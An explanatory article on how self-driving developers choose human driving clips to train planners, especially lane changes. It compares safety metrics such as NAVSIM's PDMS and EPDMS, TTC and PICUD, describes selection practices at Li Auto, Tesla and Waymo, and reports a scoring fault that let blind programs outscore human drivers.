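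The score is still 0.92 if the lane on the left is for oncoming traffic and happens to be empty. Dauner and colleagues wrote a measure of driving direction, but left it out of the first challenge after they had technical problems and found that several extra measures had little effect. A later version records it but gives it zero weight. Zhu and colleagues found that some planners drove the wrong way more often after training that raised their PDMS.

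Traffic behind the car also counts for very little. The TTC test ignores it, and the planner is not at fault under the rules if the car is rear-ended. The driver who left six metres would lose no points even if the car behind hit hers.

The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from an earlier planner and competition. *NAVSIM* reports that equal weights would have left the top three in its 2024 challenge unchanged. The ranking of those entries was therefore robust, but when a filter applies a threshold to the score, the weights determine which faults a clip can have and still pass. *NAVSIM* drops scenes in which the human driver scores below 0.8. A driver who passes every other test needs 52% of the reference progress to reach 0.8. With a comfort failure, she needs 92%. With a TTC failure, she can score at most 7/12, or 0.58, so the scene is always dropped.

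When Dauner and colleagues scored human drivers before any filtering, the drivers passed the comfort test 99.9% of the time, passed the TTC test 97.9% of the time and stayed in the drivable area 97.0% of the time. Dauner and colleagues say that low human scores often come from wrongly drawn boxes around objects or an overestimate of the car's own size. A PDMS filter on human driving may therefore remove many labelling errors and relatively little bad driving. *NAVSIM* used the filter partly to remove such errors.

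### What the extended score added

*Hydra-MDP++* (2025) argued that the original terms leave out too much of driving, and added traffic lights, lane keeping and a further comfort test. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in the supplement to *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, revised these into the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS, for the second version of NAVSIM:

$$EPDMS = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

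Driving direction ($DDC$) is now a gate. The score depends on how far the car travels in an oncoming lane within any one second, outside junctions. Less than 2 metres gets full marks, 2 to 6 metres half, and 6 metres or more zero. At 100 km/h, a car covers 6 metres in about a fifth of a second. Traffic-light compliance ($TLC$) is also a gate, which the car fails if any of its corners enters a junction area marked as closed by a red light.

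The two new comfort terms check whether movements follow smoothly from one another. History comfort ($HC$) attaches the plan to the last 1.5 seconds of recorded driving and tests the combined trajectory for comfort. Extended comfort ($EC$) compares plans made at successive moments, so it has no obvious meaning for a recording of one human drive.

Lane keeping ($LK$) is the measurement most relevant to lane changes. Outside junctions, a car fails if its centre stays more than 0.5 metres from the nearest lane's centreline for over two continuous seconds. According to Cao and colleagues, the version in *Hydra-MDP++* penalised even a momentary deviation, so every lane change would fail. They chose two seconds to allow decisive lane changes and penalise hesitant ones.

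But the smooth six-second lane change is more than 0.5 metres from both centrelines for 2.45 seconds, so it also fails if the four simulated seconds cover the middle of it. A lane change of that shape must finish within 4.9 seconds to be certain of passing, and must take at least 4.7 seconds to stay within Regulation 157's target of 1 m/s². These limits are approximate because real steering varies. Still, most of the assisted systems in the Nashville study took seven seconds or more, so many of their lane changes would probably count as hesitant under the lane-keeping term.

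EPDMS softens this by giving the planner full marks on any term where the recorded human driver scored zero. Cao and colleagues give the example of a lorry that hid a traffic light, so that the dataset wrongly labelled the light as red and the human appeared to run it. The rule makes sense for comparing planners, but in a filter on human clips it would compare the driver with herself and turn every term she failed outright into a pass. A developer who uses EPDMS to select recordings therefore has to switch the rule off.

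The score is also used outside the benchmark. The Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS metrics* describes a tool that calculates the score, using the same weights, for Autoware, an open-source driving system.

### Learned measures

Learned measures take their weights or boundaries from data. Some developers now train critics on driving logs or query vision-language models, but much of the work on lane changes is older and simpler.

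In 2019, Pierson and colleagues built a score that adds up the risk from each nearby vehicle at the car's position. Each vehicle's risk forms a hump around it, stretched according to its relative speed and skewed in its direction of travel. They fitted the shape of the hump to recordings from German motorways and American roads. A score below 1 meant low risk, 1 to 5 medium, and above 5 high. High scores typically matched swerving, tailgating and similar behaviour.

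The score largely tracks crowding. On the German motorways, the average speed was 28 m/s at low risk and 20 m/s at high risk, partly because stop-and-go traffic scored as risky. When vehicles were moving sideways faster than 0.5 m/s, their average sideways speed was 0.78 m/s at low risk and 1.11 m/s at high risk. Pierson and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether drivers moved over quickly to escape danger or created the danger by moving quickly. A filter that kept only low scores would favour open roads and might discard good evasive driving.

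Zhang uses three anomaly detection methods to find lane changes that are unlike the rest. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags records that take only a few splits to separate from the others. Local Outlier Factor flags records whose surroundings are sparser than those of their neighbours. Robust Covariance fits a bell-shaped distribution to the data and flags records far from its centre.

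Isolation Forest found every lane change that Zhang had labelled sudden, but also flagged 31% of the normal ones. Local Outlier Factor found 88% of the sudden lane changes and wrongly flagged about 1% of the normal ones. Robust Covariance found no sudden lane changes. Zhang's acceleration threshold marked 47% of the records as abnormal, so the supposed anomalies were common. Even with better labels, these methods only detect unusual driving, so if most drivers in a dataset cut in too closely, that will look normal.

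In a 2018 study by Cheung and colleagues, 100 participants watched animated reconstructions of motorway traffic and rated a highlighted car on a seven-point scale for aggressiveness and five other traits. The team used linear regression to predict the ratings from five features of the car's path, which they had scaled to comparable ranges. For aggressiveness, driving faster than nearby cars had a weight of 4.04, drifting within the lane had 1.63, and jerk while changing lanes had 0.88. The paper calls this jerk "longitudinal", but it corresponds to lateral jerk as defined here.

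The same jerk had slightly negative weights for "reckless" (−0.10) and "threatening" (−0.28). Cheung and colleagues also cite Murphey and colleagues, who found that jerk during lane changes was more closely related to aggressiveness than jerk along the lane. These results give lateral jerk some support as a sign of aggressive driving, but in the 2018 ratings it was a much weaker sign than relative speed. The participants watched from outside the car, so they judged how the driving looked and could not feel the steering.

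## How do developers choose which driving to learn from?

A developer who has chosen a metric still has to decide what to apply it to, and the same metric can work quite differently depending on that choice. The developer can score drivers over a long period and use what the best ones record, or score each clip on its own. Developers can also keep only the moments around certain events, such as a driver taking back control from the system, or generate paths that nobody drove and keep those that pass a test.

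### Selecting drivers

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto chooses training data partly by choosing drivers. Lang Xianpeng, its vice president for smart driving research, describes the process in *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*, a translated 2024 interview in KrASIA. His teams first defined a good driver, using their own subjective evaluations of how cars perform, then looked for owners who met that standard. Even a skilled driver falls short, Lang said, if she often accelerates or brakes sharply, steers suddenly or triggers automatic emergency braking. Only 3% of Li Auto's 800,000 owners, about 24,000 people, qualified. Their recordings, together with good data the company already had, came to millions of clips.

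Scoring drivers rather than single clips makes sense because sharp braking is rare. Suppose a careful driver brakes sharply once per 1,000 km on average and a careless one five times. A 200-metre clip will contain a sharp brake 0.02% of the time for the careful driver and 0.1% for the careless one, so a filter on single clips keeps nearly everything from both. But over 1,000 km, if the events are independent, a limit of two sharp brakes admits 92% of careful drivers and only 12% of careless ones.

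Li Auto's rule covers some of the faults that make a lane change undesirable. A driver who regularly swerves will fail on steering, and one who regularly squeezes into short gaps and then brakes for the traffic ahead will fail on braking. But the signs Lang listed all come from the driver's own car. They don't cover signalling, hesitating on the line, entering a lane illegally or the gap left to the car behind. If that gap is six metres, the driver behind may have to brake sharply, and if he also owns a Li Auto, the braking counts against him.

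Who the rule selects also depends on where people drive. An owner who crosses a crowded city every morning has many more reasons to brake than one who mostly uses quiet motorways. Unless Li Auto compares owners on similar roads, the 3% will include too few people who merge in dense traffic every day, and a planner needs to learn from them. Selecting drivers rather than individual clips also lets in a chosen owner's occasional bad lane changes, unless a second filter scores the clips, and excludes the good lane changes of the other 97%.

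### Selecting clips

Tesla has paid people, many of them in Buffalo, New York, to grade videos of human driving, according to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* quoted in Greenspun (2023). Musk told the graders to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained its planner on videos of such driving. Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, denied that the planner would only be as good as an average driver, saying "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well".

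According to Isaacson, the planner did not work well until it had at least a million clips, and became really good after 1.5 million. Grading 1.5 million clips is expensive but possible. At 30 seconds each, it takes 12,500 hours, or about seven people working full-time for a year, and several times that if most clips fail and have to be replaced. But by early 2023, when the project had analysed 10 million frames of video, almost two million cars were collecting billions of frames a day. The graders can only have seen a tiny share of this, so some automatic rule or random draw must have chosen what reached them.

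A grader applying the Uber standard can judge things that acceleration data cannot show, such as whether the driver had a reason to change lanes and whether she was allowed to. But passengers award Uber's stars, and like the occupants of car D in the Nashville study, they are badly placed to notice the effect on the driver behind. Teslas have eight cameras, so a grader could check the rear view, but the standard doesn't require it.

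Later accounts suggest that Tesla's priorities changed over time. Reuters interviewed nine former labellers and a former self-driving engineer for an investigation published in May 2026. The labellers had mainly reviewed video of cars driven by Full Self-Driving, marking good and bad driving and passing problems to engineers. Five of them said priorities shifted with directives from Musk and the engineers. Four former employees said managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project, on sunlight, followed a video that showed a reflection from a passenger's watch blinding a camera.

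Five employees also told Reuters that the clips regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One labeller had seen a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. If reviewers flag a fault and nobody acts on it, the planner may still learn from the faulty driving.

These accounts are recollections. Reuters did not review the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. The labellers saw only the clips managers assigned them, so they cannot say how common any fault was. Their accounts are also weak evidence about the Buffalo graders, who judged human drivers.

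For a 2024 report, Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla labellers, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. Some said Tesla had told them to ignore signs forbidding U-turns or turns on a red light. Quartz quotes one who called this "a driver-first mentality". If their account is right, Tesla's standard could count an illegal turn as good driving. More careful grading would not fix this, because the problem would be in the standard itself.

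*NAVSIM* selects clips automatically and for a different purpose. It uses its composite score, PDMS, to rate two drivers in each scene: a trivial baseline that holds its speed and heading, and the human who made the recording. If the baseline scores above 80%, NAVSIM drops the scene as too easy. It also drops the scene if the human scores below 80%, which ensures that the remaining scenes have an acceptable solution. Filtering lowered the baseline's average score from 79% to 22% and raised the human average from 91% to 95%.

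About 103,000 training samples and 12,000 test samples remained. The source data contains 120 hours at two frames per second, so these samples are roughly 13% of the frames, although the filter may not account for the whole reduction.

The baseline test tends to keep lane changes that drivers had to make and probably removes many needless ones, though nobody designed it to. Suppose a driver moves left on a straight, empty motorway. The baseline would stay in its lane and score close to 1, so NAVSIM drops the scene regardless of how she drove. If a stopped lorry blocks her lane just ahead, the baseline hits it and scores 0, and NAVSIM keeps the scene as long as she scores at least 0.8.

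Researchers still use these selections, as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) shows. *MORE* (2026) uses the term "human-reference filter" for a rule in NAVSIM's second version, but the rule affects only the EPDMS score and removes no clips: a planner isn't penalized for failing where the human driver also failed.

### Selecting events

When a Li Auto owner takes over from the system, the car sends the data back automatically. A generative model then produces similar scenes to use as test problems, and the company can search its archive for more training material. The retrained planner must correct the original error and then pass a wider set of tests before release. Lang said the process ideally needs no human intervention.

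A takeover shows that the driver wanted something different, but not why. A Tesla owner commenting under Greenspun's post wrote that he intervenes because he has lost patience with some manoeuvres, often left turns across traffic. Suppose the system is waiting for a proper gap on a motorway, and an owner like him takes over and forces his way in. A pipeline that treats every takeover as a correction would label the waiting as a mistake and the cut-in as the correct behaviour.

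*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer program as the expert instead. It builds on DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which a planner drives, an expert corrects it in the situations it gets into, and the corrections are added to the training data. This gives the planner examples of recovering from its own mistakes. The method runs in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the expert has direct access to the positions and speeds of other vehicles.

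In one run, the expert takes over after an infraction, such as a collision or running a red light. In another, it takes over when the simulation predicts a collision less than a second away that braking alone cannot prevent. It can also take over when the predicted collision is 1 to 1.5 seconds away, if it finds a safe alternative in two of four consecutive frames. In both runs, it also takes over when the planner has barely moved for ten seconds but the expert would have driven on. For infractions, the team keeps the two seconds on either side of the takeover.

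A rule-based filter then keeps a sample if any of these holds:

- The planner and the expert disagree about the target speed by more than 0.5 m/s.
- The car is going more than 10% faster than the target speed.
- The steering differs by at least 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

The filter removes events with an average speed below 0.5 m/s, since the planner learns little from a car stuck in traffic. It also removes recordings made after a takeover if both their average and final speeds are below 0.3 m/s. About 51,000 samples remained.

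These thresholds measure disagreement with the expert, so they only help if the expert is right. Zhong and colleagues tested this with PDM-Lite, a commonly used expert program. They used it to generate a plan at each moment in the two seconds before a collision, then simulated the result. The car still hit something in 29.6% of cases, and in 43.2% of those from the last second. An expert plan could therefore differ enough from the planner's to pass the filter and still end in a crash, so the team built an expert that considers more ways to avoid a collision.

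The planner has only a front camera with a 110-degree view, so the team discards the frames before a collision if the other vehicle was out of sight. For lane changes, this removes many cases in which a car is approaching from behind in the new lane. That is sensible for this planner, which could not have seen the car, but a planner with rear cameras would learn very little from the remaining data about the gap behind it.

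Developers can also look for dangerous situations in recordings where nobody took over. Puphal, Ramtekkar and Nishimiya (2025), in *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, did this at Honda with over 500 hours of public data. For each pair of road users, their model assumes that both hold their speed along the paths they actually took, with growing uncertainty about where they will be. Where the two clouds of possible positions overlap, there is some chance $P$ of a collision. The model adds this up over the next eight seconds:

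$$R = \int_0^{8} S(s)\,\frac{P(s)}{\Delta t}\,ds, \qquad S(s) = \exp\left[-\int_0^{s}\left(0.56 + \frac{P(u)}{\Delta t}\right)du\right]$$

$\Delta t$ is 0.25 seconds. $S$ gives later dangers less weight because people have time to avoid them. A small risk four seconds ahead counts about a tenth as much as an immediate one. Puphal and colleagues keep any pair with $R$ of at least $10^{-9}$. They also keep chains in which one vehicle endangers a second and the second endangers a third, as can happen when a driver cuts across a line of traffic.

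Unlike time to collision, this measure can respond to a short gap between cars at the same speed, because the clouds overlap. Close following is one of the paper's examples of a valuable situation. Puphal and colleagues want hard cases for testing, so they keep situations that a developer filtering for good driving would want to remove. That developer could reverse the rule, but $R$ describes a pair of vehicles and does not show which driver created the danger.

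The choice of measure determines whether lane changes are selected. Puphal and colleagues compared their risk measure with Kalman difficulty, which flags a road user whose position after eight seconds is at least 10 metres from a straight-line prediction. A lane change moves a car only about 3.5 metres sideways, so on a straight road at a steady speed it would not be flagged, however small the gap to other vehicles. Of 67.8 million road users in the data, the risk measure flagged more than 1.5 million that Kalman difficulty did not.

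Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, select other people's manoeuvres. While the recording car waits at a red light, a car nearby may be doing something more instructive, so they train the planner on that car's path too. A candidate must be on the road, visible throughout the scene and never more than 50 metres away. They then add up how much its heading $\theta$ changes, and draw cars at random with probabilities that rise with the total:

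$$h_i = \sum_t |\theta_i^t - \theta_i^{t-1}|, \qquad p_i \propto e^{h_i/\tau}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly the draw favours cars that turn a lot. Sonmez and colleagues describe heading change as a proxy for turns, lane changes and parking, but it is a poor proxy for lane changes. The smooth six-second lane change from the previous section, at 100 km/h, turns the car by 0.042 radians and back, so $h$ is 0.084. For a right-angle turn at a junction, $h$ is 1.57. With $\tau$ at 0.5, one of the values they tried, the lane change is 1.2 times as likely to be drawn as driving straight, and the turn is 23 times as likely.

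Completing the same lane change in three seconds raises the value from 1.2 to 1.4, so the metric scores sudden lane changes slightly higher than smooth ones. Measurement noise could easily obscure both values. Independent jitter of half a degree in each recorded heading would add almost 1 radian to $h$ over ten seconds at ten readings per second.

Sonmez and colleagues welcome abrupt lane changes and near-collisions as rare behaviour that the planner's training data should include. The extra data raised the planner's scores in most of their simulations, but they acknowledge that some of the drivers it copies may be unsafe, and suggest classifying drivers in future work. That would be hard to do well because a neighbouring car is in view for only seconds, whereas Li Auto can follow an owner from trip to trip.

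### Selecting generated paths

Zhong and colleagues built an expert that works out how to avoid a collision itself, so it does not depend on a recorded driver having done the right thing. When braking alone would not prevent a collision, it shifts the planned path sideways in steps of 0.2 metres, up to 3 metres, and simulates each version. Outside junctions, the car also brakes to a stop. Inside them, it can instead slow to a half or a quarter of its current speed. The expert keeps the first path that avoids every predicted collision and stays within half a lane's width plus 0.2 metres of the original route. If no path meets both conditions, it brakes fully along the original path.

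A developer can produce such examples for situations that human drivers rarely handle well. But the test assumes that other road users will not react, and it does not limit how rough the manoeuvre can be.

### What companies disclose

The exact thresholds above come from research papers. Companies are much less specific about how they choose training data. Lang, for example, gave no figures for how sharp or frequent braking has to be before it disqualifies an owner. The 3% figure also does not measure how accurate the selection is. If 4% of owners really drive to Li Auto's standard, a rule that finds half of them and wrongly admits 1% of everyone else would also select about 3% of owners, and about a third of those selected would be unsuitable.

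Waymo's Critic works on a larger scale. Waymo says that "teacher" models produce the training signals for the "student" models that review driving logs. In a later post, Waymo says the Critic examines millions of road miles a week. The post lists faults the Critic flags but doesn't give the thresholds for flagging them or any error rates.

Waymo presents the Critic as a safeguard against its driving system "grading its own homework", but it builds both on the same foundation model, so they could share some blind spots. An independent error rate would help show whether they do. In slides from 2026, Waymo still lists finding the most valuable data among the main challenges of training its models efficiently.

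Waymo's public dataset marks some road users as interesting according to rules such as "agent A changed lanes". Puphal and colleagues report that Waymo has not published the exact definitions or thresholds, so they could not recalculate the marks and had to compare their own selection with the marks Waymo supplied.

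## How can a bad lane change pass the filter?

Suppose a developer keeps a lane-change clip only if the time to collision (TTC) stays above 3 seconds, the lateral acceleration below 2 m/s² and the lateral jerk below 5 m/s³. This hypothetical filter uses common metrics, and its TTC limit is much stricter than the 0.9 seconds in NAVSIM's score. It would remove a lot of bad driving, but it would also keep a dangerous cut-in and discard a sensible swerve because of how the metrics are calculated.

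### A smooth cut-in

A driver on a motorway moves 3.5 metres to the left over six seconds and ends up nine metres ahead of another car. Both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

The gap isn't closing, so the TTC has no finite value and the clip passes that test. If she steers along the S-shaped path described earlier, her lateral acceleration peaks at 0.61 m/s² and her jerk at 0.64 m/s³. Both are far below the limits, so the filter keeps the clip.

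But the driver behind has a headway of only 0.3 seconds, and the UN formula requires a gap of 30 metres. Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios*, use a measure that does show the danger, the potential index for collision with urgent deceleration (PICUD). It assumes that both cars brake equally hard to a stop and that the driver behind starts late, after a reaction time $t_R$. The result is the distance left between them:

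$$PICUD = \frac{v^2 - v_r^2}{2a} + d - v_r t_R$$

The two cars travel at the same speed, so PICUD is the 9-metre gap minus the 30 metres the car behind covers during a one-second reaction time, or −21 metres. A negative value means a collision. If the car in front brakes at 3.3 m/s², the value in the paper, and the car behind brakes equally hard one second later, they collide about 3.2 seconds after the car in front starts braking.

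The invented filter would detect that braking and discard the cut-in, because the TTC would drop below 3 seconds in less than a second. If the car in front never brakes, none of the three metrics shows any danger, so the filter keeps the cut-in.

Now suppose the lane to the left is empty and there is debris ahead. The driver reacts well by making the same move in three seconds. Her lateral acceleration peaks at 2.44 m/s² and her jerk at 5.12 m/s³, so the clip fails both steering tests and the filter discards it.

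*Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) lists this weakness as one of TTC's two major shortcomings. Even so, a high TTC is easy to overinterpret. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) notes that TTC rises as the speed of the car cutting in approaches that of the car behind, and says this gives the car behind more time to react. This is true as long as both cars hold their speed.

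TTC works much better when the car behind is closing quickly. In *Gap Acceptance During Lane Changes by Large-Truck Drivers* (2017), every collision-avoidance manoeuvre the researchers detected happened at a TTC below 4 seconds. But a lane change into a closing gap can still pass the filter. If the car behind is doing 118 km/h instead of 108, the TTC at nine metres is 3.2 seconds.

### Thresholds, averages and windows

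The smooth cut-in passes because the filter doesn't measure the distance to the car behind. The filter can also pass bad lane changes based on quantities it does measure.

One reason is that a threshold treats all the lane changes it accepts alike. With this S-shaped path, the limit on lateral acceleration discards any lane change quicker than 3.3 seconds. A driver who moves over in 3.4 seconds reaches 1.9 m/s², three times as much as a driver who takes six, and both pass. A single threshold also ignores the setting, so a limit that suits one setting will make errors in others. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) notes that a TTC of 3 seconds could be dangerous between vehicles moving fast on a highway, but not necessarily in a cooperative lane change or on the approach to an urban junction.

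Averaging can hide a short dangerous period. Suppose that in a 20-second clip, whichever car is behind has a headway of two seconds for the first 15 seconds and 0.3 seconds for the last five. The average is about 1.6 seconds, which looks comfortable. The same thing happens when a developer averages over a driver's trips. Someone who leaves two seconds in 96 lane changes and 0.3 seconds in four has an average of 1.9 seconds.

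The clip may also end too early. In the Nashville study, drivers often tolerated a short gap for a while and then gradually widened it. Suppose the driver behind waits two seconds after the other car crosses the line, then slows at 0.5 m/s². If the clip ends three seconds after the crossing, the gap has grown by 25 centimetres. The driver would need to slow for about eight seconds to restore a one-second headway, so this clip contains almost none of his reaction, even for a metric designed to measure it.

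Finally, the filter may measure the wrong vehicle. Lateral acceleration and jerk describe only the car that changes lanes. TTC also depends on a second vehicle, which the developer has to choose, and the car ahead is often the easier choice because forward-facing sensors detect it best. Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal examined 199 lane changes between two cars in busy traffic on Interstate 80 in California. In 156 of them, the gap was closing only with the car behind, and in 32 only with the car ahead. A filter that checked only the car ahead would therefore miss most of the closing gaps. Drivers also tended to leave a smaller safety margin behind them than in front.

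In *NAVSIM*, a planner that used only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8, compared with 84.0 for a version that also had lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Dauner and colleagues suspect that sensors covering the sides and rear matter little because the score excuses certain collisions from behind.

### Errors in the recording

All of these metrics depend on recorded positions, and small errors in those positions can move a clip across a threshold. Suppose the car behind is nine metres away and closing at 3.2 m/s, so the TTC is 2.8 seconds and the filter should discard the clip. If the tracking software underestimates the closing speed by 0.3 m/s, the TTC becomes 3.1 seconds and the filter keeps it. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at junctions, warns that small position errors can substantially change TTC, PET and DRAC. It cites a comparison in which automatically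 calculated PET was generally more robust than TTC, though both were less reliable than values from accurate reference tracks.

Broken tracks and mistaken identities also tend to cluster where two road users are negotiating who goes first, according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of 56 sources on roadside sensors and safety metrics. A tracking system can therefore do well on standard benchmarks and still be unsuitable for judging conflicts.

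If the car behind disappears from the data, the filter's default determines whether the clip passes. NAVSIM's time-to-collision (TTC) term starts at 1 and changes to 0 only if the program finds a violation. A filter with the same default would pass the clip.

Smoothing reduces these errors but also hides abrupt movements. Smoothing the recorded positions with a 1.2-second moving average lowers the three-second lane change's measured peak lateral acceleration from 2.44 to 1.85 m/s² and its peak jerk from 5.1 to 3.9 m/s³, so it now passes the filter. This is the right result if the driver was avoiding debris, but a driver who lurches sideways for no reason will also pass.

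Developers who use a public dataset often can't control or inspect how its tracks were smoothed. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains 103,354 scenarios of 20 seconds each, and the software that produced its tracks used both earlier and later frames to place each vehicle. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compares these tracks with independent recordings of driverless taxis, which the team filmed from a helicopter in and around Phoenix in January 2023. The team estimated the error in its own tracks by checking them against the video by hand.

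The researchers found 13 lane changes by these Phoenix taxis with a car both ahead and behind in the new lane, and compared them with 200 from the Waymo data. For the six seconds around each crossing, they recorded the car's movement along and across the road, and its gap and speed difference to each of the other two cars. They then calculated how much each pair of lane changes differed, after allowing for differences in timing and correcting for the error in their own tracks. On average, the Phoenix lane changes differed more from the Waymo ones than the Waymo ones did from each other (p = 0.0086).

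Zhang and colleagues conclude from their tests that the Waymo data contains too few short headways and sharp decelerations. In queues at traffic lights, for example, the second human driver followed the first after 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 2.3 seconds in older video measurements from three American junctions. But headways between human drivers in Phoenix did not differ detectably from those in the Waymo data.

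Smoothing may explain some of these differences, but the study cannot show how much, because the Waymo recordings were made in several cities before 2021 and the taxis' software had changed by 2023. The evidence on lane changes is also weaker than the p-value suggests, because the 2,600 comparisons between the two datasets all involve the same 13 manoeuvres and so are not independent. Still, a developer who filters this dataset for hard braking should check whether the tracks preserve it.

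### What the filter leaves behind

A filter that misses one type of bad driving also concentrates it. The numbers in this table are invented to show how.

| | In the archive | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt bad lane changes | 400 | 5 |
| Smooth cut-ins | 100 | 95 |
| Good lane changes | 9,500 | 8,550 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,650 |
| Bad clips as a share of the total | 5% | 1.2% |
| Smooth cut-ins as a share of the bad clips | 20% | 95% |

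The filter removes four fifths of the bad clips, but nearly all the bad clips that remain are smooth cut-ins. Their share of the collection rises from 1% to 1.1% because the filter discards 10% of the good clips and only 5% of the cut-ins. Someone watching randomly chosen clips from the selection would see about one cut-in in every 90.

An average of 1.1% may also understate the effect on the planner. Most of the good clips show lane changes into plenty of space, so they give the planner little information about what to do beside a nine-metre gap. Suppose that 40 of the good clips show a driver moving into a similarly short gap, perhaps because the driver behind was already slowing to let her in. The planner then has 135 examples of lane changes into short gaps, and 70% of them are cut-ins. When it meets a short gap, it will probably rely mostly on these 135 examples.

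Collecting only lane changes makes this worse. Many drivers see a nine-metre gap and wait for a better one, which is the behaviour the planner should learn. A recording of a driver who waits contains no lane change, so it never enters the collection.

Tightening the existing limits doesn't help either. Halving the limit on lateral acceleration to 1 m/s² would probably remove the last abrupt lane changes, along with every good one quicker than 4.7 seconds, but the six-second cut-in would still pass.

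### Adding more metrics

The developer could measure what the filter missed by requiring the car behind to have a headway of at least one second after the lane change. In the same invented example, this rule might remove 90 of the 95 cut-ins and miss the other five because of tracking errors. Together with the five abrupt lane changes, that leaves ten bad clips.

The rule also discards good driving. In dense traffic, people often merge less than a second ahead of the car behind, and its driver has usually agreed to it. Germany raised a similar objection to the UN gap rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a fifth of the good clips fail, the developer loses 1,710 of them, or 19 for every cut-in removed. Most of these will come from busy roads. The rule removes the 40 good examples of short gaps too, so the five remaining cut-ins are the planner's only examples of such lane changes.

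This may still be a good tradeoff, since bad clips fall to about 0.15% of the collection. But the developer would need other data to teach the planner to merge in heavy traffic.

Many other metrics would add much less than the headway rule because they overlap with the existing ones. In the invented filter, the acceleration limit already discards S-shaped lane changes quicker than 3.3 seconds. The jerk limit discards only those quicker than 3.0 seconds, so it has no additional effect on them, although it may catch a driver who twitches the steering wheel. DRAC, the braking needed to avoid a crash, is zero whenever the gap isn't closing, so it misses the smooth cut-in for the same reason as TTC.

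A more sophisticated TTC can fail in the same way. Salah and colleagues describe a two-dimensional version that predicts where both vehicles' outlines will be and finds when they first overlap. They report that ordinary TTC can differ from higher-dimensional versions by roughly 20%, even in critical situations, so the refinement is worthwhile for many lane changes. But in the smooth cut-in, both cars have the same forward speed. If they hold their current speeds and directions, the car changing lanes stays nine metres ahead of the other as it moves sideways, so the outlines never overlap.

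PICUD does flag the cut-in, but at equal speeds it is negative exactly when the headway is shorter than the assumed reaction time. If a developer already requires a one-second headway, adding PICUD with a one-second reaction time rejects no additional lane changes at equal speeds. PICUD is stricter than the headway rule when the car behind is faster.

Filtering on metrics that measure different things catches more bad clips, but it also rejects more good ones. If each of ten unrelated rules discards 5% of the good clips, only about 60% pass all ten. If the rules overlap heavily, the developer loses fewer good clips but catches fewer bad ones.

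Adding more rules of this kind also can't bring back the clip of the driver who swerved around the debris, because a clip has to pass every rule and a new rule can only discard more clips. To keep the clip, the developer has to add an exception, such as lifting the steering limits when something blocks the lane. In a related criticism, *DriveCritic* (2025) argues that EPDMS, the extended NAVSIM score, lacks awareness of context even with its additional terms.

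### An exception that hid a fault

EPDMS has one broad exception, which excuses a planner's failure where the recorded human driver failed too. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced it for manoeuvres that the context justified. The exception assumes that when the human failed, either the driver had a good reason or the scene contained a labelling error.

*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested driving programs that cannot detect other road users. One, Ignore-All, drives straight ahead with a target speed of 15 m/s. Another follows the planned route on a map. On the 12,146 scenes of the NAVSIM test set, Ignore-All scored 79.6 and the route-following program 79.2, higher than both the recorded human driving (74.0) and PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner (67.1). The two programs should have scored badly, because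 the scorer had the positions of the other road users.

The cause was a numerical fault. Before simulating a path, NAVSIM discards the path's speeds and estimates them again from its positions. With the software versions in the audit, this calculation could produce impossible speeds, such as a starting speed of −491 m/s for a car doing about 12.5 m/s. The simulated cars then travelled far off the road. The human driver's path went through the same calculation, and in the median scene the simulation put the human 7.2 kilometres from the intended path.

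So the human appeared to fail the tests for drivable area, driving direction and lane keeping in almost every scene, and the exception turned all other failures on those tests into passes. For Ignore-All, this happened in more than 99.9% of scenes on each of the three tests. The scorer could no longer distinguish a car that stayed on the road, in its lane and facing the right way from one that did none of these. The collision and TTC terms still worked, but a car kilometres from the road rarely comes near other road users.

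Wei and colleagues confirmed this by changing one part at a time. When they calculated the speeds directly from the positions and kept the exception, the human scored 88.9, PDM-Closed 86.2, the route-following program 45.1 and Ignore-All 13.3. When they kept the fault and switched off the exception, the human and Ignore-All both scored 0.00. The exception therefore also made the fault harder to notice, because anyone who saw human drivers score zero would have looked for a bug, but a score of 74 seems plausible.

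A developer who filters clips by EPDMS has reason to worry about the numerical routine, even if its results look reasonable. On a set of 450 scenes, with the exception on, the average human score ranged from 62.8 to 98.8 when only the routine or software versions changed. A filter with a threshold of 80 could therefore select quite different clips on two installations.

The audit covers one configuration of NAVSIM and one type of scoring. Published evaluations rarely state which numerical libraries they used, so Wei and colleagues could not determine how many reported results the fault affected. They also defend the exception's purpose, because strict scoring can give human drivers a score of zero in highly interactive scenes.

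The exception also affects training data when the software works properly. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) examines a training file for the planner GTRS-Dense. The file contains scores for 16,384 candidate paths in each scene. If the human scored zero on a term, the program that wrote the file gave every path full marks on that term. NAVSIM's screening of human drivers does not prevent this for lane keeping or traffic lights, because the screening uses the original PDMS, which has no term for either.

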